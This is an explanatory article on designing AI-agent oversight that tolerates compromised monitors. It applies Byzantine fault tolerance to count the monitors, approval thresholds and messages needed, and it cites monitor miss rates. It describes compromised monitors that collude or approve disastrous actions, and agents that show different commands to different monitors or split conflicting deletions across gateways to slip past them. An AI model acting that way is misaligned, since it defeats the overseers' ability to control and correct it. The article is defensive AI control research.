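# The overhead cost of AI oversight that still works when some monitors are compromised

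## What is the problem of overseeing AI with monitors that may be compromised?

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as running commands, editing files, paying invoices and sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many companies that deploy agents have a second model, a rule-based program or a person approve or reject proposed actions before they happen. This check adds more overhead if it has to be reliable even though some of the checkers may not work properly. Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, called Byzantine fault tolerance, since the late 1970s, and their results are the natural starting point for estimating the overhead.

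Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent with access to a company's servers to free up disk space. After an hour of work, the agent proposes a command that deletes a set of old database backups. The record of the job, which consists of the engineer's request, the agent's earlier commands and their output, is 20,000 tokens long (tokens are the units of text a language model reads), or about 15,000 words. The command can't run until the monitors approve it, and someone or something has to read enough of the record to tell whether the engineer wanted those backups deleted.

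The engineer using an AI is the obvious person to review its actions, but people review badly when they have to do it all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and met one plainly dangerous command among the routine permission requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers would presumably have taken more care with their own code. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests they may not read them closely.

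Models do most of the checking, and a monitor has to understand what the agent is doing. The models best able to do so are often closely related to the agent, with the same developer, similar training and perhaps the same flaws, so an overseer who doubts the agent has some reason to doubt them too. Researchers in AI control, who study how to get useful work out of models that might be working against their overseers, often use a weaker but trusted model as the monitor and reserve human reviewers' limited time for whatever it flags. Another option is to use several capable monitors, none of them fully trusted.

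Relying on one monitor creates a single point of failure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which one model-based monitor judges each risky action before it runs. On 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff, the monitor blocked 0.4% of the acceptable ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. These errors came from a monitor working as intended. A monitor working against the overseer could approve any action, and there would be no second monitor to block it.

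### Monitors, gateways and two ways of going wrong

A *monitor* is a model, program or person that examines an agent's proposed action and returns a *verdict*, approve or reject. A *gateway* is simple trusted software that collects the verdicts and applies a fixed rule to decide whether to execute the action. In the backup example, the gateway would hold the only credentials for the backup server, so the agent could not bypass it. The number of monitors is n, the number of compromised monitors the overseer wants to tolerate is f, and the number of approvals the gateway requires is q. An action with fewer than q approvals goes to a person, which is called *escalation*.

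A *compromised* monitor may do anything, including lie, stay silent, coordinate with other compromised monitors, or behave perfectly for months and then approve one disastrous command. A *fooled* monitor runs as intended but returns a wrong verdict. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) makes this distinction and gives an example of the second case, in which an attacker forges a supplier's invoice e-mail with his own bank account, and uncompromised monitors that rely on the e-mail approve the payment. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) uses the term "epistemic fault" for much the same thing, a component that follows the protocol exactly but gets the substance wrong.

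Fooled monitors and compromised monitors need different remedies. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools from what the monitor reads, so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction can persuade the monitor to approve. This makes the monitor harder to fool but doesn't help if it is compromised. Adding monitors helps when one is compromised, but it protects against fooling only to the extent that the same trick doesn't work on the added monitors.

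Zanolini calls a rule *safe* if no bad action gets past it, and *live* if every good action goes through. A gateway can trivially be safe by rejecting everything, or live by approving everything. Suppose the gateway requires approval from all n monitors. A single compromised monitor then cannot get backups deleted that the company still needs, but it can block every legitimate clean-up by rejecting it or never answering. If one approval is enough, the same monitor can no longer block anything, but it can get any action approved. Useful rules lie between these extremes, and they need enough honest monitors that the compromised ones can neither block good actions nor get bad ones approved.

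### From flight computers to generals

Byzantine fault tolerance came out of aviation. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins. Computers would have to keep such an aircraft steady, and the crew could no longer take over if a computer failed. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the design of a computer that the research institute SRI International was developing for this job. It ran each critical task on several processors and took a vote on the results, typically two out of three.

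Keeping the processors' clocks roughly in step was harder. In the traditional method, each processor read all the clocks and set its own to the middle value. Suppose clock A reads 100 and clock B reads 102, while a faulty clock C shows 99 to A and 103 to B. The middle of 99, 100 and 102 is 100, so A keeps its own time. The middle of 100, 102 and 103 is 102, so B also keeps its own time. Both good clocks have followed the procedure correctly, but they drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues reported that no procedure for three clocks can prevent this, though four clocks can survive one bad one. They also refused to dismiss such behaviour as too malicious to be realistic, and would rule out only what they could prove was sufficiently improbable.

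Clock C has a *Byzantine fault*, meaning that it misbehaves arbitrarily, which can include showing different things to different observers. Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called *equivocation*. Pease, Shostak and Lamport stated the problem in general form in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Without digital signatures, tolerating f faulty processors requires 3f + 1 processors in total, so tolerating one requires four, not the three that engineers had generally assumed until then. The SIFT team had formulated the problem before Lamport arrived at SRI, and he has since said that he often gets unfair credit for inventing it.

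He did supply the name. Lamport had noticed how much attention a rival puzzle about dining philosophers received, and concluded that his problem needed a story. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, while traitors among them may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. (The generals were Albanian in the original title, until a colleague remembered that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

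An AI agent can equivocate in the same way by showing a harmless command to one monitor and the real one to another. In Zanolini's deployment, the gateway receives one copy of the action and forwards it to every monitor, so the agent cannot show them different commands.

In a *crash*, a component stops and sends nothing more, which is a much milder fault than a Byzantine one. Lamport and colleagues concluded that reliability in the face of arbitrary faults seems "inherently expensive", and that the only way to reduce the overhead is to assume something about how components fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats language models' errors as crashes, so it uses 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f faults. That means three agents instead of four for one fault, and 21 instead of 31 for ten. The classification is doubtful, because a crashed component adds nothing to a vote, while a model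 in error adds a wrong answer. The smaller number may still be right, but if so, that is because of who counts the votes.

### A proposal to run AI systems as redundant modules

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, April 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply the whole scheme to AI. To tolerate f bad modules, it proposes running 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel on the same input and acting only on an output that a quorum of them supports. A *quorum* is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to act; in the standard protocols it has 2f + 1 members. Tolerating one bad module therefore takes four modules, three of which must agree. The modules should differ in architecture and training data, ideally come from different vendors, and affect one another only through the vote. The paper cites the Space Shuttle as a precedent. The Shuttle flew with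 four computers running identical software and a fifth running independently written software, in case one bug disabled all four.

The paper discusses cost only briefly. Tolerating one fault takes four times the computation in the worst case, voting adds delay, and the extra machinery can itself contain bugs. The paper acknowledges that this may be impractical for very large models or where milliseconds matter. It includes no measurements, no estimate of how often a vote would block something useful, and no method for choosing f.

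The factor of four also comes from an arrangement that replicates the modules doing the work. Replicating the coding agent this way would mean running the hour-long clean-up job four times and then comparing four final commands that might differ in form. Having four monitors read one finished record would probably take much less compute, because reading 20,000 tokens usually takes less than producing the work behind them. Modules that must agree with each other also have a harder task than monitors that each report to a gateway. It is therefore not obvious that the factor of four applies to oversight.

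### What the overhead consists of

*Overhead* is everything that robust monitoring adds to the cost of running the agent, and it has four parts. The monitors use computation. They, or the gateway, exchange messages. The agent waits for the verdicts. And some good actions get blocked, which takes up a person's time. Three of these fit into a simple sum, taken per action:

> overhead = (monitors called × cost per verdict) + communication + (blocked actions × cost of human review)

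Here "blocked actions" means the share of all proposed actions that are good but not approved. Bad actions also take time to review, but they aren't counted because catching them is the purpose of oversight. The sum also leaves out delay, because a second of waiting hardly matters in an overnight job but matters a great deal in a moving car. If the monitors work in parallel, the delay is the time until the q-th approval arrives, so silent monitors increase it by making the gateway wait for slower ones.

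With four monitors, checking the backup command requires reading 80,000 tokens, which costs 8 cents at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens. If a human review costs five dollars, a system that blocks 0.4% of good actions, as Anthropic's monitor did, adds 2 cents per action for review. The quick first stage of the same monitor, used alone, blocked 8.5% of good actions. At that rate, review would cost more than 42 cents per action, about five times the cost of running all four monitors. Real systems can reduce this cost. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent first looks for another way to do the job, and a person steps in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Still, the example suggests that counting model calls, the usual measure of cost in discussions of redundancy, can miss the largest expense.

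### Assumptions that come with the theory

The classical results depend on conditions that the designers of a flight computer could create, or at least estimate. It is much less clear that AI monitors meet these conditions.

The overseer has to know an upper limit on f, the number of compromised monitors. Wensley and colleagues used the number of active components in a processor and the record of similar hardware to estimate how often processors fail. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a language model turns against its overseer. If four monitors all run the same model, the number of compromised ones may well be either zero or four.

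The gateway has to be trustworthy. Zanolini puts a compromised gateway out of scope, as most work of this kind does. This condition is probably the easiest to defend, because a program that counts approvals can be short enough for a person to check line by line. Some evidence also supports keeping the counting away from the models. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that language-model agents can fail to agree even in settings where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, and that putting classical filters around the agents helped. In the experiments of *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single Byzantine agent could make agreement collapse.

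Majority voting relies on honest monitors judging correctly. Lamport and colleagues assume that processors that are not faulty produce the same output when they get the same input. That is reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for a question such as whether an instruction to "free up disk space" permits deleting last year's backups. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of the five modules in a self-driving car classify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. This is the right outcome only if the four are right. An overseer who expects honest mistakes needs two more numbers: e, the number of uncompromised monitors that may wrongly approve a bad action, and u, the number that may wrongly reject a good one or fail to answer. The classical results set both to zero.

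Finally, failures must not spread. In SIFT, a processor could read any other processor's memory but write only to its own, and the processors ran slightly out of step so that one electrical disturbance was less likely to corrupt several copies of a task at once. These barriers let the designers treat hardware faults as uncorrelated. AI monitors have no such barriers by default. In the published designs that Zanolini reviewed, each monitor sees everything the agent did, so a misleading sentence planted in the record of the backup job would reach all of them.

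## How many monitors does it take to tolerate a given number of compromised ones?

The number depends on what the overseer asks the monitors and on who acts on their answers. If every correct verdict comes with evidence that anyone can check, f + 1 monitors are enough to tolerate f compromised ones. If the question is factual and a single gateway counts the verdicts, 2f + 1 are needed. If several parties have to reach the same decision, or the monitors may have seen different things, 3f + 1 are needed. Zanolini sorts approval rules for AI agents in this way and describes all three counts as classical. Only working out which kind of question a given check involves is specific to AI.

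| Kind of check | Monitors in total | Enough to act | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict carries evidence anyone can check | f + 1 | one valid piece of evidence | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Factual question, one gateway | 2f + 1 | f + 1 approvals | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Several parties must agree, or inputs may differ | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 approvals | 4 | 7 | 10 |

These figures assume that uncompromised monitors never make mistakes. Allowing for mistakes raises them, often by more than the compromised monitors do.

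### Verdicts that come with evidence

Suppose the company digitally signs its retention policy, which requires keeping every backup for ninety days. A monitor that rejects the deletion of a thirty-day-old backup can attach the policy, and the gateway can check the signature and the date without trusting the monitor. An approval could likewise carry an order, signed by the engineer, that lists the files to delete. A compromised monitor can withhold such evidence but can't forge it. At least one of f + 1 monitors is uncompromised and will supply the evidence, so the gateway can act on the first valid piece it receives. With only f monitors, all might be compromised and send nothing.

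A monitor can often prove that a command breaks a rule by citing the rule, but it can seldom prove that a command breaks no rule. The gateway then has to treat the lack of an objection as approval, which is safe only if it waits long enough for the one uncompromised monitor to finish reading. For many questions about an agent's work, such as what "free up disk space" covers, there is no such proof either way.

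### A factual question and one gateway

Now suppose the verdicts are bare approvals and rejections, but the question has a true answer that every uncompromised monitor will report, such as whether a command deletes only files older than ninety days. The gateway executes the command once q of the n monitors approve it. For safety, the f compromised monitors must not be able to reach q alone, so q > f. For liveness, the other monitors must be able to reach q even when the compromised ones reject or stay silent, so q ≤ n − f. Since q is a whole number, both conditions can hold only if n − f ≥ f + 1, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. With three monitors, one of them compromised, the gateway requires two approvals.

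No cleverer rule can manage with 2f. Take two monitors, A and B, either of which may be compromised, and compare two situations:

- The command is good. A is compromised and rejects it, and B honestly approves it.
- The command is bad. A honestly rejects it, and B is compromised and approves it.

The gateway receives the same verdicts in both cases, but it should execute the command in one and refuse it in the other. The argument works for any 2f monitors if half take the role of A and half take the role of B. Zanolini proves that it also rules out schemes that give weight to rejections or use timeouts, however fast messages travel.

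With exactly 2f + 1 monitors, a simple majority is the only rule that is both safe and live. With more monitors, the overseer can choose between thresholds. For example, with five monitors and one compromised, any q from two to four works, and a higher q tolerates more bad approvals but fewer missing answers.

Safety alone takes only f + 1 monitors, because if all of them must approve a command, at least one uncompromised monitor has to approve it. But a single compromised monitor can then block every good command. The other f monitors are there to prevent this, and they are probably worth the money. In the backup example, a monitor's reading of the record costs 2 cents and a human review costs five dollars, so a third monitor pays for itself if it prevents one needless review in every 250 actions.

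The 2f + 1 agents in *The Six Sigma Agent* are therefore enough to tolerate f compromised ones, even if those misbehave arbitrarily, provided that a trusted gateway counts the votes and the question is factual. Under the same conditions, the four modules that deVadoss and Artzt propose for tolerating one fault could be reduced to three.

### When several parties must agree

Sometimes there is more than one gateway. Suppose the company keeps one copy of each backup in Dublin and another in Oregon, each behind its own gateway. It can safely delete either copy, but not both. Three monitors check the deletions, one of them is compromised, and each gateway requires two approvals.

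The agent asks monitor A to approve deleting the Dublin copy and monitor B to approve deleting the Oregon copy. Each request looks acceptable, so both approve. The compromised monitor, C, approves both requests. Each gateway now has two valid approvals, and both copies are deleted, even though A and B each correctly judged the request the agent showed them.

The remedy is to make quorums so large that any two of them share an uncompromised monitor, because that monitor won't approve two conflicting commands. Two groups of q monitors out of n have at least 2q − n members in common. This overlap has to exceed f, so the condition is

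> 2q − n > f.

The uncompromised monitors must be able to form a quorum by themselves, so q can't be larger than n − f. Putting q = n − f into the condition gives n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. With four monitors and three approvals required, any two quorums share at least two monitors, at most one of which is compromised, so the agent can get three approvals for one of the deletions but not for both. Pease and colleagues used the same overlap count in their proof that 3f + 1 processors are enough.

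The argument assumes that an uncompromised monitor remembers what it has already approved. A language model usually starts each check with no memory of earlier ones, so the software around it would have to keep a record and refuse to sign a second, conflicting approval.

When messages are unsigned, no other procedure can reach agreement with fewer participants than the larger quorums need. Lamport and colleagues show this with the story of the generals, in which one of three, a commander and two lieutenants, is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 2 may be lying, in which case the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack, or the commander may have given them different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which, so he has to attack either way. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives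 the order to retreat has to retreat, whatever the other one reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

The result extends to larger armies. Suppose a procedure allowed 3f generals to cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f imaginary generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f of the parts, so the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like these, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. For the three-general case they rely on the rigorous proof from 1980.

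The problem becomes solvable with four generals. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority among his own order and the two reported to him. If the commander is loyal, his order makes up at least two of the three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they make the same choice even if the commander sent them different orders.

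Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of monitors needed. Lamport and colleagues show that getting loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another is just as hard as getting them to choose the same plan. The same limit presumably applies to monitors that exchange suspicion scores and only need to end up with roughly equal ones.

Zanolini also puts questions of judgement in this group, such as whether an e-mail is appropriate. Honest monitors may reasonably disagree about these, so separate gateways can't assume that honest verdicts will match and have to settle on one outcome. If the honest monitors are evenly split, the compromised ones decide. Lamport and colleagues accept this, because when loyal generals are split "neither decision could be called bad". That is less reassuring when one decision is an irreversible deletion, and an overseer might prefer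 to send close votes to a person.

### What lowers the figure

Digital signatures stop participants from misreporting what others said. If the commander signs his orders, Lieutenant 2 can't invent one, and a lieutenant who sees two conflicting signed orders has proof that the commander is a traitor. Pease and colleagues show that, with signatures, the loyal participants can agree on what everyone said no matter how many traitors there are. But if the participants then take a majority vote, the traitors must still be in the minority for the decision to be reliable. This fits the 2f + 1 figure that Lamport gives for signed messages in a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues.

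The saving depends on messages arriving on time. In the 1980 model, delays are negligible, so a participant that fails to send a message is exposed as faulty. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol for networks like the internet, where a message may arrive late or not at all. The protocol uses signatures but still needs 3f + 1 machines. A participant has to be able to proceed after n − f answers, because the other f may never come. But the missing answers may belong to honest, slow machines, and f of the answers that did arrive may come from compromised ones. The honest answers received must outnumber the compromised ones, so n − 2f > f, which again gives n > 3f.

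Castro and Liskov consider it dangerous to make safety depend on treating any machine that misses a time limit as faulty. An attacker can slow down honest machines until the others exclude them, which is generally easier than taking control of one. AI monitors look more exposed to this than ordinary servers, since their response times vary with the length of the record and the load on the provider.

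A single gateway avoids the problem because it never has to choose between the answers it has received so far. It can wait for approval number f + 1, and if its deadline passes, it hands the action to a person. Delay then wastes time and money, but it can't get a bad command executed.

Trusted hardware can also reduce the number of machines needed to 2f + 1. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gives each machine a small trusted log, called A2M. Before the machine sends a statement, it has to enter the statement in a numbered slot, and the log certifies both the text and the slot. The log's interface provides no way to replace an entry, so a faulty machine can still send a false statement, but it can't send different versions to different recipients.

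Two quorums no longer need an uncompromised monitor in common, because even a compromised one can't certify two different statements for the same slot. Any overlap is enough, so the overlap condition 2q − n > f becomes 2q − n > 0, and with q = n − f this gives n > 2f. In a test on a networked file system, the version that Chun and colleagues built for 2f + 1 machines had about 4% more overhead than the standard protocol, and about 24% more than a single unreplicated server. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Veronese, Correia and colleagues, reaches the same 2f + 1 with a simpler trusted service, essentially a counter that never assigns the same number to two messages. They call one of their protocols MinBFT, and consider the service simple enough to run on commercial hardware.

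*Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) shows that trusted components can't raise the number of tolerable faults unless more than two thirds of the participants have one, so equipping only a few monitors would not help. Researchers disagree about whether using trusted components to reduce the number of machines is worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues (2023) listed three limitations of protocols that do this. Bessani, Correia and colleagues replied in *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), and three of them had also worked on the protocols of Veronese and colleagues.

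An overseer of AI agents usually has a simpler option, because the gateway that forwards one copy of each action is already a trusted component of this kind, and one gateway can serve all the monitors. If the company routed both the Dublin and the Oregon deletions through one gateway, which sent the monitors a record of what it had already deleted, three monitors would be enough. But no agent could act while that gateway was down.

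### Replicating the gateway instead of the monitors

A company that can't accept such a single point of failure can replicate the gateway and leave the number of monitors at 2f + 1. The idea comes from *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003). In earlier systems, the same 3f + 1 machines agreed on the order of incoming requests and carried them out. Yin and colleagues split this work between two groups. The first group has 3f + 1 machines, which agree on the order and issue a certificate that fixes it. The second group has 2g + 1 machines, which carry out the requests, where g is the number of faulty machines that group can tolerate. The client accepts a result once g + 1 machines in the second group report it.

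A simple majority is enough in the second group because the certificate ensures that all its uncompromised members work on the same request. The agreement group acts like a single trustworthy gateway, even though some of its machines may be faulty.

The split saves money because carrying out requests costs far more than agreeing on their order. Carrying them out takes more processing and storage, and if each machine runs independently written software to avoid shared bugs, developers have to write every version. The agreement machines can all run the same generic program.

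Model monitors fit this pattern well because each one reads 20,000 tokens in the backup example, while an agreement machine handles short signed messages and runs no model. Tolerating three compromised monitors takes seven monitors instead of ten, which reduces the cost of reading from 20 cents per action to 14. The company can also plan for different numbers of compromised monitors and faulty gateway servers. For example, it could run seven monitors to tolerate three compromised ones, but only four small servers to tolerate one faulty one. The reading cost doesn't include the messages those servers exchange.

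Yin and colleagues found that their prototype had higher overhead than earlier systems when requests needed little processing and the load was light, but lower overhead when requests needed more processing and the load was heavy. A model reading a long record requires extremely heavy processing, so the split should reduce overhead even more than it did in 2003.

Their method requires all correct machines to give the same result for the same request. For programs that use the time or random numbers, the agreement group supplies those values so that every machine uses the same ones. Fixing the random numbers may make two copies of one language model answer alike, but it won't do so for two different models, which an overseer worried about shared flaws would want to use. Restricting the answer to approve or reject makes the verdicts easy to compare, but honest monitors can still give wrong ones.

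### Adding honest mistakes

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, July 2026) extends the counts to honest mistakes, allowing for e wrong approvals and u wrong rejections or missing answers.

A bad action can then collect f approvals from compromised monitors and e from fooled ones, so a safe gateway needs q > f + e. A good action can lose f approvals because compromised monitors withhold them and another u through mistakes or silence, so a live gateway needs q ≤ n − f − u. Some q satisfies both conditions only if

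> n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1.

Zanolini reached the same number in October 2026 with a different argument. In his notation, b monitors are compromised, a may wrongly approve and r may wrongly reject. At most a + b monitors can approve a bad action, and at most r + b can fail to approve a good one. If these two groups could together include every monitor, the gateway could receive identical verdicts for a bad action and a good one, as in the example with A and B. So their sizes must add up to less than n, which gives a + r + 2b < n. With b = f, a = e and r = u, this is the same condition. The proof by He and Yu shows that this many monitors are enough, while Zanolini also proves that no rule can be safe and live with fewer.

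Each compromised monitor counts twice toward the number needed because it can both approve bad actions and reject good ones, and the overseer has to fix the rule before knowing whether an action is good or bad. Mistaken approvals matter only for bad actions and mistaken rejections only for good ones, so each counts once. Counting mistaken monitors separately from compromised ones reduces the number needed when one kind of mistake is much more common than the other, but not when e and u are equal. With f = 1, e = 0 and u = 3, the gateway needs six monitors, but it would need nine if the mistaken monitors were treated as compromised.

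If several gateways must agree, the overlap condition 2q − n > f stays as it was. A fooled monitor may approve the wrong command, but it doesn't approve two conflicting ones. Mistakes still make it harder to form a quorum, and combining the overlap condition with q ≤ n − f − u gives

> n > 3f + 2u,

which has to hold in addition to n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1.

With one monitor in each category (f = e = u = 1), a single gateway needs five monitors. The quorum size q must be more than 2 and no more than 5 − 2, so q = 3. If several gateways must agree, n must be more than 5. Six monitors work with q = 4, since any two quorums of four share at least two members.

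| f | e | u | One gateway: monitors | Approvals (q) | Several gateways: monitors | Approvals (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

In two of these rows, agreement requires no extra monitors. This happens whenever e is at least f + u, because the overseer already needs so many approvals to guard against mistaken ones that any two quorums overlap enough. If AI monitors often miss bad actions, the difference between 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 may matter less than the classical theory suggests.

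He and Yu present mistaken but rule-abiding monitors as a fundamentally different class of fault, whereas Zanolini thinks a 1988 bound for mixed faults already covers them. The required number of monitors is the same under both views.

### How large are e and u?

An overseer can't know in advance how many monitors will misjudge a particular action, so *The Honest Quorum Problem* defines e and u as limits that hold with a stated probability. If mistaken approvals exceed e at most 1% of the time, and missing approvals exceed u at most 1% of the time, both limits hold at least 98% of the time. The limits apply only to the kind of work and the model versions on which they were measured. He and Yu suggest measuring again about every thirty days and whenever a model changes. They also prove that some limit on e, or some independent check on the truth, is necessary. Without either, the same set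 of signed approvals could accompany a good action or a bad one, and no way of counting them could tell the two apart.

Realistic error rates make e surprisingly large. Suppose one monitor is compromised and each of the others misses 17% of bad actions and blocks 0.4% of good ones, the rates Anthropic measured for its own monitor. Assume, optimistically, that their mistakes are independent. The classical answer for one compromised monitor is to use three monitors and require two approvals. A bad action then gets through if either uncompromised monitor misses it, which happens 31% of the time, compared with 17% for a single monitor known to be uncompromised. With five monitors and three required approvals, the figure is still about 14%.

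Letting through fewer than 1% of bad actions while also allowing for one mistaken rejection means planning for e = 3, which takes seven monitors and five approvals. About 0.9% of bad actions then get through. Six monitors with five approvals would let through only about 0.4%, but the compromised monitor could then block a good action whenever any of the other five wrongly rejected it. That would happen to about 2% of good actions, and human review of them would add nearly 10 cents to the average cost of a good action. The seventh monitor costs 2 cents and removes almost all of that review cost.

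So honest mistakes, even independent ones, raise the number of monitors needed to tolerate one compromised monitor from three to more than six. Shared mistakes are worse. If a single trick can fool every uncompromised monitor, then e = n − f, and the condition q > f + e becomes q > n, which requires more approvals than there are monitors.

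## How much must the monitors communicate?

If one trusted gateway collects the monitors' verdicts and acts on them, n monitors need 2n messages per check, one to each monitor and one back. Checking the backup command takes eight messages with four monitors and fourteen with seven. The monitors never contact one another, so nearly all of the delay is the time they spend reading.

If the overseer can't trust any single gateway, several machines, either the monitors themselves or replicated gateway servers, have to agree on which verdicts came in, even though some of them may misreport what they received. Two measures describe how much communication this takes. *Message complexity* is the number of messages that uncompromised machines send in the worst case. *Round complexity* is the number of successive steps in which machines send messages and wait for the others' messages, so more rounds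 mean more delay.

### Relaying what everyone said

With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants need to exchange reports only once. Two traitors can defeat a single exchange even in a larger army, because one can send conflicting orders while the other misreports what he heard. The lieutenants then also have to relay the reports they receive, and with three traitors they have to relay reports of reports.

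Lamport and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. The commander sends his order to n − 1 lieutenants. Each lieutenant then plays commander in a smaller exchange, designed for f − 1 traitors, to pass what he received to the other n − 2. Each of those does the same with n − 3 others, and so on through f + 1 rounds. The lieutenants then take majority votes, starting with the innermost exchanges and working outwards. The total number of messages is

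> (n − 1) + (n − 1)(n − 2) + … + (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1).

The total is 9 messages for one traitor among four generals, 156 for two among seven, 3,609 for three among ten, and 108,384 for four among thirteen. These messages spread only one general's order. If every monitor has to share its own verdict, each takes a turn as commander, which multiplies the total by the number of monitors.

### Signed messages and the problem of the last round

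Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, eliminated this explosive growth with digital signatures. Nobody can misreport a signed order, so the lieutenants don't need majority votes and only have to make sure they all see the same orders. A lieutenant who has seen one order follows it, and one who has seen two conflicting orders falls back on a default, which for an AI monitor would presumably be to reject.

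Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog on distributed computing, explains that the difficulty is the last round. Suppose the commander is the only traitor and there are two rounds, one for sending orders and one for passing them on. The commander sends nothing in the first round, then sends an approval to one lieutenant in the second. That lieutenant has no time to pass it on, so he approves while the others, who have heard nothing, reject.

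Dolev and Strong's remedy is to require more signatures on messages that arrive later. Each participant adds its signature when it relays an order, and in round k everyone ignores any order with fewer than k different signatures. An order accepted in round f + 1 therefore has f + 1 signatures. At least one belongs to an uncompromised participant, which has already sent the order to everyone else. Each participant relays at most two orders, because two are enough to expose the commander. This limits the total to about 2n² messages, however large f is. Dolev and Strong also show that f + 1 participants can do all the relaying, which cuts the number of messages to the order of nf but takes one more round.

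They also proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer, even if faulty participants only fail to pass messages on. The proof connects a run in which the commander orders approval to one in which he orders rejection through a long series of intermediate runs. With only f rounds, each run is so similar to the next that some uncompromised participant can't tell them apart. That participant must make the same decision in both, and the other uncompromised participants must agree with it, so the decision can't change from approval to rejection anywhere in the series.

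If all the participants are software, the extra rounds add little delay. At a tenth of a second per round, tolerating three compromised participants takes four rounds, or 0.4 seconds. But the protocol depends on timing, because a message doesn't count if it has too few signatures for the round in which it arrives. Decentralized Thoughts points out that a participant can't prove afterwards when a message reached it. A gateway that was offline during the exchange would therefore have to trust what the participants report as the result, which is safe only if most of them are uncompromised.

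### PBFT and HotStuff

The protocol of Castro and Liskov, usually known as PBFT, stays safe even if messages arrive late. One machine, the *primary*, puts incoming requests in order, and the machines confirm each request in three phases:

- **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a number and sends it to the other n − 1 machines. This takes n − 1 messages.
- **Prepare.** Each of those n − 1 machines tells all the others that it accepts this number for this request. This takes (n − 1)² messages.
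- **Commit.** Each of the n machines, once it has enough matching messages, tells all the others so. This takes n(n − 1) messages.

In total, n machines exchange 2n(n − 1) messages, not counting the original request and the replies. That is 24 messages for four machines, 84 for seven and 19,800 for a hundred. The prepare phase stops a dishonest primary from giving two requests the same number, because any two quorums share an uncompromised machine. The commit phase preserves the decision if the machines later replace the primary.

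These messages are short, and in normal operation PBFT authenticates them with codes that take much less computation than signatures. Castro and Liskov tested a replicated networked file system and found it only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one, though Chun and colleagues later measured a larger gap.

*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) replaces the exchanges among all machines with exchanges through one leader per *view*, or turn. The other machines send their votes only to the leader, which sends back proof that enough of them voted the same way. If the proof consisted of n − f separate signatures, sending it to every machine would again take about n² signatures. HotStuff therefore uses a *threshold signature*. Each machine produces a partial signature, and the leader needs n − f of these to make one signature of fixed size, which anyone can check with a single public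 key.

Each step then takes n − 1 messages with one signature each. A view has eight steps. The machines report the latest proof they hold, the leader and the machines go back and forth three times, and the leader announces the decision. That makes 8(n − 1) messages per view.

| Machines (n) | Faults tolerated (f) | Trusted gateway | Oral messages, one order | PBFT | HotStuff, one view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
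| 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 156 | 84 | 48 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 3,609 | 180 | 72 |
| 13 | 4 | 26 | 108,384 | 312 | 96 |
| 100 | 33 | 200 | about 10⁶⁵ | 19,800 | 792 |

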